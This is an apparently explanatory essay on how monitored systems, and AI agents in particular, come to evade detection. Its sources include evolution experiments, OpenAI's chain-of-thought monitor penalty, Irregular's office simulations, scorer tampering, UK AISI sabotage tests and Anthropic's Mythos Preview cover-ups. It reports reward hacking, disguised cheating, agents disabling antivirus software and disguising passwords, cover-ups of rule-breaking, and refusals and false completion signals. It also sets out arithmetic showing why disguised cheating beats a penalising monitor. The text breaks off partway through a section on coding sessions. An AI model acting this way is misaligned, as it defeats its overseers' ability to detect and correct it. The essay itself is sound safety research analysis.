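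Another precaution is to send each log entry to a second computer as soon as the first one writes it. An intruder who takes over the first computer cannot erase the copies already sent. But an intruder who controls the program that writes the entries can still leave things out from then on, and copying a false entry does not correct it. The second computer also needs its own storage and protection, and a central collection of logs can expose a great deal about the people whose activity it records.

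From August 2004, intruders at Vodafone Greece tapped more than 100 mobile phones, most of them belonging to members of the government and senior civil servants. They hid the tapping software with a rootkit on an Ericsson telephone exchange. The rootkit also disabled the logs that would have recorded the software's use, so a copy of those logs on another computer would have had the same gap.

The tapping came to light because the intruders installed a faulty update. Text messages stopped arriving, and the exchange automatically produced a failure report. Ericsson's engineers investigated and found the list of tapped numbers. Guarino had also noticed XCP's files without help from his antivirus software, and connected them with Sony BMG because he remembered buying a CD. Defenders cannot count on such luck, but they can combine independent signals, such as a computer's own logs, network traffic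 recorded by other equipment, and complaints from users.

The benefit of combining monitors depends on how independent their signals are. If two monitors each miss 10% of intrusions, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of intrusions will get past both. If both read the same log, an intruder who falsifies the log deceives both, and the second monitor adds almost nothing. False alarms increase unless the monitors raise them on the same events. Two monitors that each flag 1% of innocent events, independently of each other, will together flag almost 2%. Somebody has to check every flagged event. A defender who reduces that work by acting only when both monitors agree will miss every intrusion that either of them misses.

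## Evasion produced by selection: digital organisms and models penalised by a monitor

Some malware behaves well in a sandbox because its author added a check for sandboxes. Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, found similar behaviour in programs to which nobody had added such a check. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from people who run evolution on computers, describes what he found.

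### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves inside a simulated world. Copying sometimes introduces random errors, or mutations. The organisms compete for limited resources, so the ones that copy fastest come to dominate the population. When an organism performed certain tasks, the system ran its code faster, which let it copy itself faster.

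Ofria wanted to study an advantage other than copying speed, the ability to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any gain in speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. The system kept these organisms because they seemed not to reproduce in the test, but back in the population they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

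This required no intention or knowledge of the test. A mutation that speeds up copying everywhere also speeds it up in the test, so the system deletes the mutant. A mutation that stops copying everywhere passes the test, but the mutant leaves no descendants. A mutation that stops copying only when the test inputs appear also passes, and it has almost no effect on the organism elsewhere, so it can persist. If a descendant later mutates to copy faster, the test still shows no copying, and that descendant outbreeds the others. Lehman and colleagues don't give the order of the real mutations, but this order would have been enough to produce the evasion.

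An organism that got through Ofria's test passed on the trait that let it through, unlike a virus copy that escaped a scanner thanks to the Mutation Engine.

Ofria next changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs that the organisms met in the population. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. The system tested each mutant only once, so one that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. A mutant that got through could benefit from its extra speed for the rest of its life.

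Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. He now measured the organisms in the environment where they lived, so behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped them.

Another system in the collection, GenProg, evolves repairs for faulty software. It scored each candidate repair by comparing the repaired program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although their programs were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring program gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. When researchers limited programs' processor time, GenProg evolved programs that slept forever and so used none.

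The anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues show that evasion can arise in programs with no language, no model of an observer and no goals. The collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they chose the 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising.

### OpenAI puts a monitor's verdict into the reward

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in that it makes a language model's rewarded attempts at a task more common. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and five colleagues, describes what happened when the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's reasoning.

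The model was in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models. In each task, it received a partly written software project and instructions to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that each check one part of the code. The model alternated between reasoning in text and taking actions, such as viewing or editing a file. It was meant to write the missing code, but it could also pass by tampering with the tests or how they ran.

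During training the model found two reward hacks that worked in nearly every task environment. Each spread quickly until OpenAI's staff noticed it and fixed the bugs behind it. The model often stated in its chain of thought that it planned to use these hacks, sometimes with the words "Let's hack".

To catch such cheating, the researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a simple prompt. They compared a version of this monitor that read only the monitored model's actions, including its code edits and commands, with one that also read its reasoning. The version with access to the reasoning was far more effective, catching almost every hack that the other caught and many that the other missed. This comparison covers only hacks that at least one version caught, so it doesn't show how many got past both.

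Reading the model's reasoning helped the monitor because an edit can look harmless on its own. A change that disables a check may resemble an ordinary repair, and a deliberate fault in 10,000 lines of new code may be very hard to find. A written plan to cheat is easy to recognise.

The researchers then tested whether the monitor could also stop the cheating. During training, they lowered one model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning, and compared that model with one trained without the penalty. In this experiment the monitor read only the reasoning, not the actions.

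The penalised model solved more tasks honestly than the other model and cheated less often, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one published example, the model's reasoning reads like an ordinary search for a bug, and then the model edits a test so that it passes regardless of what the code does. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the penalty had almost ended the cheating.

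OpenAI says the penalised model learned to hide its intent, and advises developers not to apply strong pressure of this kind. That description of the model goes slightly further than the result, which shows only that the reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. The model might have planned to cheat and left the plan out of its text, or cheating might have become a habit that needed no written plan. Training would have rewarded both. OpenAI also notes that the model could hide in this way only because the monitor could not see its actions.

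### How a penalty for detected cheating can favour disguise

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model can solve its tasks honestly 20% of the time, while cheating always passes the tests. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0. The developer adds a monitor and gives 0 to any attempt the monitor flags. The monitor flags 90% of open cheating, 5% of disguised cheating and no honest work. The average rewards are then

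- 0.20 for honest attempts,
- 0.10 for open cheating,
- 0.95 for disguised cheating.

Without the monitor, both kinds of cheating would earn 1. The penalty therefore makes open cheating earn less than honesty, as the developer wanted, but hardly changes what disguised cheating earns.

Suppose that 50% of the model's attempts are honest at first, 45% are open cheating and 5% are disguised cheating. Under the simplest training rule, each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by that kind's average reward divided by the average reward over all attempts. This multiplier corresponds to ω in the Price equation. In the first round the overall average is 0.1925, so the multiplier is about 1.04 for honest attempts, 0.52 for open cheating and 4.94 for disguised cheating.

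| Rounds of training | Honest | Open cheating | Disguised cheating | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 41% |
| 1 | 52% | 23% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 29% | 6% | 65% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% | 91% | 5% |

After three rounds, more than nine attempts in ten are cheating, but the monitor flags only one in twenty. The penalty had seemed to be working after the first round, when honest attempts were slightly more common and the monitor flagged about half as many attempts as before.

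If h is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and d is the chance that the monitor flags disguised cheating, disguised cheating earns more than honesty whenever

1 − d > h

Disguised cheating is therefore a greater risk on hard tasks. If the model could solve 96% of its tasks honestly, honest work would earn more reward than disguised cheating, even with this imperfect monitor. The example keeps h fixed, but a real model usually gets better at its tasks during training. That may be one reason OpenAI's penalised model ended up cheating less than the comparison model, whereas the model in the table ends up cheating more than it did at the start.

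A harsher penalty could discourage disguised cheating, but it would also make false alarms more damaging to honest work. Suppose that a flagged attempt loses P points instead of earning 0. Disguised cheating then earns 0.95 − 0.05P on average, which falls below the honest reward of 0.20 only when P is greater than 15. With a penalty that large, wrongly flagging one honest attempt in 100 would cut the average reward for honest work by about three quarters. If the monitor never caught disguised cheating, no penalty would discourage it.

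### Other models and new tasks

OpenAI ran its experiment on its own models and systems, which outsiders could not examine. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the effect on open models, which other researchers can download and study. As in OpenAI's experiment, the reward depended on both the task and a monitor that read the reasoning. The researchers used basic programming problems that had honest solutions, and a task called Largest Island in which only hacking could earn the reward. In both settings, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

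The models also learned to hide their cheating on the programming problems, which had honest solutions, so having an honest solution available is not enough to prevent this. These problems are more informative than tasks where only hacking is rewarded, because training on those tasks has no honest behaviour to reinforce and it is not very surprising that cheating survives.

The same researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probes still identified most of the hacking after the monitor had stopped catching it, so information about the cheating was still present in the model while it wrote reasoning that no longer revealed it. This makes it less likely that the models had lost track of what they were doing, but it doesn't show that they meant to deceive anyone. The reward had never depended on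 the probes. If it had, training might have favoured cheating that the probes could not detect either.

Hiding can also carry over to tasks outside a model's training. In experiments with two small open Qwen models, penalising reasoning that revealed reward hacking also made the models less revealing on kinds of question they had not met in training, including medical ones. A similar effect appeared in some runs when the penalty applied only to the summary the models wrote for the user, and not to their reasoning. The models could answer these multiple-choice questions without much reasoning, and the effect varied in strength between settings. Hiding may be harder to learn when a model has to reason in text to cheat.

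Beliefs about a monitor can matter as well as penalties. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that models hid more in their reasoning after learning from documents that they were being monitored.

### Whether models learn to please the grader

Besides teaching a model to disguise one kind of cheating, training might teach it more generally to work out what its grader rewards and then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They use "grader" to mean a scorer in training or testing, or a monitor in everyday use.

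This tendency is hard to observe. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to please the grader acts just like one trying to follow the developers' intentions, so training cannot penalise the first without penalising the second. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too.

They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code, for example double quotation marks around text, and users preferred single ones. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

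gap = R(grader prefers double, users single) − R(grader prefers single, users double)

The gap is positive when the model agrees with the grader and negative when it agrees with users. For the main comparison, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that styles that were already very common or very rare would not distort the result.

An earlier version of the test described only one party's preference, and it did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The documents therefore had to set the grader's preference against somebody else's. In a basic check of this version, the researchers trained three models to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom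 each model had been trained to please.

They then ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little during training. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about.

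The clearest result comes from a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

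The late version kept its promise reliably only after reading that honesty was advantageous, when its rate of broken promises fell to 9%. It had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading the other set, so these figures don't mean that the documents made an honest model dishonest. Both sets lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point, probably because all the documents discussed honesty and made it more prominent.

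Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it trained to reward hack. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version trained to reward hack.

If a grader catches and penalises every kind of cheating, a model that follows the grader does best by not cheating. But if the grader penalises only the cheating it detects, as OpenAI's monitor did, the model has a reason to disguise its cheating on any task where it expects a similar monitor, including tasks it never met in training. That tendency would be harder to correct than a habit learned on one set of programming tasks.

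It is not clear how common the tendency is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

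*Physics of RL*, which analyses a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a developer divides 10,000 attempts evenly among ten kinds of task, training has 1,000 chances to reinforce a shortcut that works on only one kind, but with 1,000 kinds of task it has only ten. Reasoning about what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, so training can reinforce it in all 10,000 attempts either way. In the simplified model, this reasoning comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, even if it was very rare at first. Whether this explains the difference between o3 and Olmo is an open question.

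### Unintended, but not untrained

Ofria deleted organisms that copied themselves faster in a test, and OpenAI penalised reasoning that revealed cheating. Neither rewarded hiding directly, but each rule gave an advantage to whatever it failed to catch. The resulting evasion was unprompted and unintended, but training made it common in OpenAI's case, so it would be wrong to call it untrained. The claim that an agent hides things "without being trained to" may therefore mean only that nobody set out to train it to hide.

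The Price equation implies that a trait can also spread without being rewarded itself, because it accompanies success. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Hiding could spread this way if the most successful attempts at a task also happened to reveal the least.

In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, hiding directly raised the reward because it avoided the penalty. A developer can remove that advantage by taking the monitor's verdict out of the reward, but this would not stop hiding that spread only because it accompanied successful work.

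To choose the right remedy, a developer has to know which pressure is causing the behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. They want developers to be able to trace a harmful trait to its cause instead of only suppressing its symptoms.

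Selection acts between attempts, when training makes some kinds of attempt more common than others. It cannot directly explain why an agent changes course partway through a run after a security tool blocks it, because no training happens at that point. It can only have shaped the habits the agent started with.

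## Office tasks in which agents got around security tools

In March 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published experiments in which agents changed their approach after a security control blocked them. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes three simulations set at MegaCorp, an invented company with working servers and software, where agents looked up documents, stored backups and wrote social media posts. Irregular used publicly available models but doesn't name them. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*, they came from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither account links a model to a particular result.

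### What happened at MegaCorp

In the document simulation, a user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which found that only administrators could open the relevant page of the company wiki. The analyst reported this and apologised. The lead agent then falsely claimed that the board of directors was furious and ordered the analyst to use every exploit it could. The analyst found a flaw in the wiki's software, gave itself administrator access and returned the confidential information.

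The backup agent saved files to a Windows server that ran antivirus software. In Irregular's scenario, an attacker with access to the company's chat system asked the agent to download a file that was in fact malware, and the antivirus software blocked the download. In the one run that Irregular describes in detail, the agent tried to switch off the antivirus software but lacked permission. It then obtained administrator rights, switched the software off and completed the download.

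The social media simulation had an author agent, which drafted posts, and a reviewer agent, which published them. A filter scanned every post for passwords and other secrets. A malicious user falsely claimed to have management's approval and asked for a post containing all the access details in a technical document. These included an administrator's password. The reviewer objected, but in some runs the author persuaded it that the decision belonged to management. When the filter blocked the post, the two agents sometimes kept disguising the password in new ways until the filter missed it.

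The disguised password is the only clear case of detection evasion. The author and reviewer hid it from the filter, but they discussed the plan in plain language, and the user already knew what the post was supposed to contain. The backup agent disabled a detector, which also counts, though it wrote openly that it was bypassing a security block. The analyst broke into a restricted page but hid nothing. Anyone who read the transcripts would have seen what the agents were doing.

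### What the prompts asked for

In a shorter online summary, Irregular says "no one asked them to" about the agents' hacking and states that no adversarial prompting was involved. The prompts in the full report support a narrower claim. None of the standing instructions mentioned security or hacking, but the backup and social media simulations both began with a malicious request. The Irish Examiner reports that agents published passwords without being asked. In fact, the user had demanded that the post itself include all access details, though nobody had asked the agents to disguise them.

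The standing instructions also put strong pressure on the agents to get results. The lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and a request to have its analysts work around obstacles creatively. The backup agent's instructions described its downloads as urgent and added, "Don't accept errors for any reason, and ensure that downloads succeed!" Taken literally, this includes errors caused by antivirus software.

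The author agent could not ask the user questions and had orders not to stop until the post was published. The reviewer's instructions described the author as exceptional and discouraged too much criticism. These instructions left the author no permitted way to report that the job should not be done, and gave the reviewer a reason to give in.

Irregular considers such wording standard practice because developers often find that encouragement makes agents more successful. That may be true of telling an agent to be creative, but an order to accept no errors for any reason goes further. A developer who wrote that order should not be surprised if an agent treated a security block as an error.

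Whether the wiki break-in was unprompted also depends on whose instructions one counts. The lead agent directly ordered the analyst to exploit vulnerabilities, so the analyst's attack was not unprompted in the sense used here. The lead agent took the unprompted step when it turned an instruction to work around obstacles into an order to attack. Even so, a company that deployed the pair would have had its wiki broken into by its own software without any person asking for it.

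### Four suggested causes and no control group

Irregular does not report how many runs it made or how often the agents misbehaved, though its summary refers to "a meaningful fraction of runs". The full report suggests that the agents usually did not misbehave in the two simulations with a malicious user. The backup agent was likely to give up once the antivirus software had blocked the file. In most runs of the social media simulation, the agents refused to post the password, and even when they agreed to try, the reviewer usually stopped when the filter intervened. The summary describes one case of an agent talking another into misbehaving, while the full report describes several.

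Irregular names four factors that appear to have contributed:

- Freedom of action: the agents could run code or system commands of their own choosing.
- Sense of agency: their instructions stressed urgency, importance and creative persistence.
- Obstacles and cues: error messages and security-related text pointed the agents towards looking for a way round. The wiki page that refused access, for example, also invited readers to report security flaws.
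- Feedback between agents: two agents that could not proceed kept pressing each other to try again.

Irregular inferred all four factors from transcripts in which agents had misbehaved, and it reports no experiment that varied one factor while holding the rest constant. It acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that not every case needs every factor. The agents that refused had the same tools, instructions and obstacles as the agents that went ahead, so these can't explain why two runs of the same simulation ended differently, though they may still have made misbehaviour more common overall. The one useful comparison comes from the backup agent, which worked alone and still got around a security tool, so agents don't always need another agent to urge them on.

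Irregular published its prompts in full, so other researchers could compare how often agents disguise the password with urgent and with neutral instructions. If agents did so in 10 of 100 runs with each, the urgency probably contributed little, but if those 10 runs all came from the urgent version and none from the neutral one, it contributed a great deal.

A few experiments have varied similar factors in other tasks. *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026) tested mostly older models on coding tasks and detected no effect of urgency or incentives alone on cheating. It did find an effect when the wording changed what the task appeared to be about. The agents could finish these tasks honestly, so urgency might still matter when something blocks the only route to the goal.

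Agents don't always try to get around an obstacle, either. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server. When the server displayed a notice refusing them access, every agent stopped, even though their logins still worked. Without the notice, every agent completed the check. But when the agents were also told that the owner had authorised the check, the most capable model ignored the notice. MegaCorp's malicious user made a similar claim about management.

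An explicit refusal may be harder to mistake for a malfunction than a bare error message. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a deployed agent that treated each failed operation as a technical fault and sought greater privileges. The paper acknowledges that loose permissions and conflicting instructions partly explain this behavior, which would also fit the MegaCorp case.

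Better evidence suggests that an agent's tools and surroundings matter. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated office accounts, found that agents probed the environment's limits at least some of the time in every combination of model and surrounding program. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 59 times as many such attempts with one surrounding program as with another. But these programs differ in many ways, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of freedom of action.

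### Irregular's interest in the result

Irregular sells security testing for AI. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, along with millions in annual revenue and partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The March report concludes that ordinary security products were not designed for agents that attack their own company. That conclusion favors Irregular's business, though it may well be right. The commercial interest doesn't suggest that the transcripts are false, but it makes it more important to know how many runs there were, including the uneventful ones.

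Irregular was also vague about numbers when its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests in an outside company's environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, acknowledged that its environment had unintentionally given models internet access. It described "a handful of cases" without giving a total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said Irregular's post contained "a lot of marketing spin".

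### Agents that edited their own scorer

Another study from March 2026, *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), does report a rate, for a simpler kind of misconduct. Agents edited code to improve a model's score on three machine-learning tasks: judging credit risk, classifying images and classifying the sentiment of short texts. The program that calculated the score was in the same folder, so an agent could also raise the score by changing the calculation. The instructions asked for a better score and did not mention tampering.

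The agents altered the scorer in about half of these runs. None tried to read the held-out test data, which would have been another way to cheat. When the researchers locked the scorer, no tampering succeeded.

The lock calculated the official score with a clean copy of the program that the agents could not reach. An agent could still edit its own copy, but the edit no longer affected the score, so tampering stopped succeeding. It is less clear whether the agents stopped trying. They had not learned to be honest, since the experiment involved no training.

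Locking the scorer increased the median running time by about 25–31%. With a control agent that made no edits, the lock and a ban on reading test data during training together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra rounds of scoring and checking that active agents trigger. The lock protected only the scorer, so a scripted attacker that the researchers wrote for comparison could still read the test data in every run until they blocked that separately.

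The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The two models, TinyLlama (about 1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (about 7 billion), were small and old by 2026. The figure also combines results from two versions of the agent, so it may not describe the typical behaviour of either. It would be exactly 50% if one version tampered every time and the other never did. Any change to the scoring program, even a clumsy one, counted as an attempt. The inflated scores show that many edits distorted the result, but the researchers did not examine whether agents concealed them. The study is evidence of cheating and of how easily a developer can stop one form of it.

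### No sabotage found in safety research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for more deliberate misconduct and did not find it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received work it might object to, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. The assistant could sabotage the work by doing it badly.

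Another model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's tool calls. In the main tests, this model was instructed to look for misalignment by getting the assistant to secretly sabotage the task. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of them and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the assistant had given reasonable grounds for doing something less than ideal.

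Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refused many of the tasks and usually explained why. For example, they wrote that a model should be able to report wrongdoing, or that it should not help train itself without human approval. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the institute's researchers format descriptions of the test scenarios.

When these two models worked without a user to talk to, they often signalled that a task was complete without attempting it. Souly and colleagues treat this as refusal, though the signal alone would mislead an overseer. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes reconsidered and did the work. This gives some support to Irregular's suggestion that repeated pressure can make a model stop refusing, although here the models went on to do the assigned task rather than carry out an attack.

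The models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before acting, it raised that possibility in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The institute could not read GPT-5's reasoning. All four models also date from 2025, and a newer one took unsanctioned actions during a security test at the institute in July 2026. Scientific American describes a run of incidents, including this one, as pointing to a control problem.

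### Why these results can all be true

Agents at MegaCorp completed the assigned task by getting around a security tool, whereas sabotage in the institute's scenarios would have ruined the task. So a model with a strong tendency to finish its work might disable antivirus software in the first setting and do honest safety research in the second. Altering a scorer fits the same pattern, because the task was to get a higher score and the edit produced one.

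The agents also differed in how free they were to decline the task. The institute's models could usually tell the user that they would not do the work, and two of them often did. MegaCorp's author agent had orders not to return until the post was published. Ozer and Nti's models stopped cheating once they were told that reporting a conflict was acceptable, so letting MegaCorp's agent decline might have changed the outcome there too.

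A finding of no sabotage also doesn't rule out rare sabotage. Irregular says real-world intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If a model misbehaves independently in one run in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 test runs reveal nothing is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. One run was enough for Irregular to show that an agent could disable antivirus software, but the institute would need a great many runs without sabotage to show that it almost never happens.

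Souly and colleagues also point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. Their test could have missed such a model. The MegaCorp transcripts are poor evidence that one exists, because those agents wrote out what they were about to do.

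## Concealment in everyday use: Claude Mythos Preview and coding agents

Ordinary use is a better guide than the MegaCorp simulations to how often agents hide things outside tests. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had already been using early versions for their own programming and research, and in a few cases those versions broke a rule and then covered it up.

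Anthropic estimates that in less than 0.001% of interactions, the model seemed to recognise an action as forbidden, took it anyway and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear cases of this in the final version, which it released only to selected customers.

### Two cover-ups

In one case, the model had to estimate a quantity without reading the database records that contained the answer. While working on an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It didn't tell the user, and submitted the leaked figure with a deliberately widened margin of error, having reasoned that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The system card's summary gives a slightly different account, in which the model tried to work out an answer independently while making sure that it wasn't too accurate. In both versions, the model could have reported the accident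 and declined to answer.

In the other case, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a flaw that let it edit them anyway, then took extra steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. A comment in its code gave the harmless reason that this would keep later comparisons of the files tidy.

Both cover-ups were unprompted. The change history had not stopped the model from editing the files, so hiding the edits only made it less likely that someone would notice and undo them.

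### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic also used two tools to examine the model's internal activations during these episodes. The first splits the activations into "features", each of which tends to become active when the text involves a particular idea. Researchers name a feature after the passages that activate it most strongly. The second is a version of Mythos Preview trained to describe activations in words.

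In the database case, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features associated with avoiding suspicion became active when the model chose its margin of error. The second finding adds little, because the model had already written that it wanted the margin to look plausible.

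The internal evidence matters more in the file case, where the only stated reason was innocent. A feature associated with strategic manipulation was active as the model removed the traces of its edits, and the second tool's output referred to a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic concludes that the model was aware of its deception in these episodes, even where its written reasoning did not make this clear.

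A third case shows how such evidence can mislead. A safety filter stopped the model from giving a program excessive permissions. The model wrote that the filter was right, then tried to get the same result in a less obvious way, which the filter also blocked. Features associated with evasion and secrecy were active, although the model's text mentioned neither. But the second tool's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate because the user would still make the final choice. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the circumvention of a check, not as showing that the model thought this was wrong. The same could be true of the file case.

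The tools have other weaknesses. The one that describes activations in words can invent details, so Anthropic trusts it mainly when the same idea recurs. An active feature may also be restraining the model. In a session where the model had been searching for passwords and similar credentials, it often refused to continue when researchers strengthened a feature associated with unsafe code. Anthropic also examined only two transcripts that it already knew contained cover-ups, which can't show how often the same features are active when a model is innocently tidying up files.

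Still, internal evidence can reveal things that written reasoning leaves out. In one training episode, this evidence suggested that the model was considering how to keep a grader from noticing certain actions, but none of this appeared in its chain of thought.

### A task to finish, and no sign of another goal

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. The cover-ups fit this reading because each protected work the model had just done for a user. The model did not conceal most of its other attempts to get around restrictions. Those that monitoring detected were never subtle and often failed, which fits poorly with a careful long-term plan.

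However, a careful plan would also be the hardest thing to detect. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but the test missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in later monitored use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to start putting faults into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The pre-release audit missed this model, but the system that monitors everyday use detected it. Finding no hidden goal in monitored work is therefore better evidence than a clean audit, though it covers only the kinds of work that staff gave the model.

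### What training contributed

Training had rewarded some of the rule-breaking. According to Anthropic, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, which let it download data and take a shortcut. Anthropic thinks such rewards may have contributed to the rule-breaking, but mainly blames accidental generalisation from training that looked harmless.

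The evidence that training taught the model to conceal is weaker. Anthropic took transcripts of misconduct, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the finished one continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks more often than the pretrained one, but concealed things slightly less often. The tendency to conceal therefore seems to have existed before reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that models pick it up from human writing. The test is imperfect because the opening part of each transcript came from a model that had been through later training, and it may have set a pattern for the pretrained model to follow.

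Anthropic's policy is to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, and OpenAI's experiment with a penalised model showed why. But Anthropic disclosed that, because of a training error, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

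*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that this was at least the second such accident, after a much smaller one with Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that checking 100 random episodes would probably have exposed the problem, if the checker knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%.

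The error could have taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning if the reward code penalised them. It explains the cover-ups themselves less well, because they happened in programming sessions, which were not among the affected areas, and a reward based on reasoning would not directly encourage a model to hide an edit from a change history. The error matters most to anyone who takes a lack of incriminating thoughts as a sign of good conduct, because training may have affected what Mythos Preview includes in its reasoning.

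Even without the error, training may have shaped the reasoning indirectly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that such accidents are not the main reason Claude models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do. Training rewards Claude's visible answers, which sometimes include reasoning, and the habits Claude learns there may spread to its private reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges a similar route. It adds that Mythos Preview first learned to reason from transcripts of older Claude models, and that some of those models' predecessors had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

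After seeing the early incidents, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise actions such as seizing extra permissions. These tasks give no reward for finishing the work, so a model earns no extra reward by taking a forbidden action more discreetly. This removes the advantage that disguised cheating had in OpenAI's experiment.

### Monitor evasion in 8,600 coding sessions

Anthropic's figures describe its own staff and model. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 real coding agent sessions. Some 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6.

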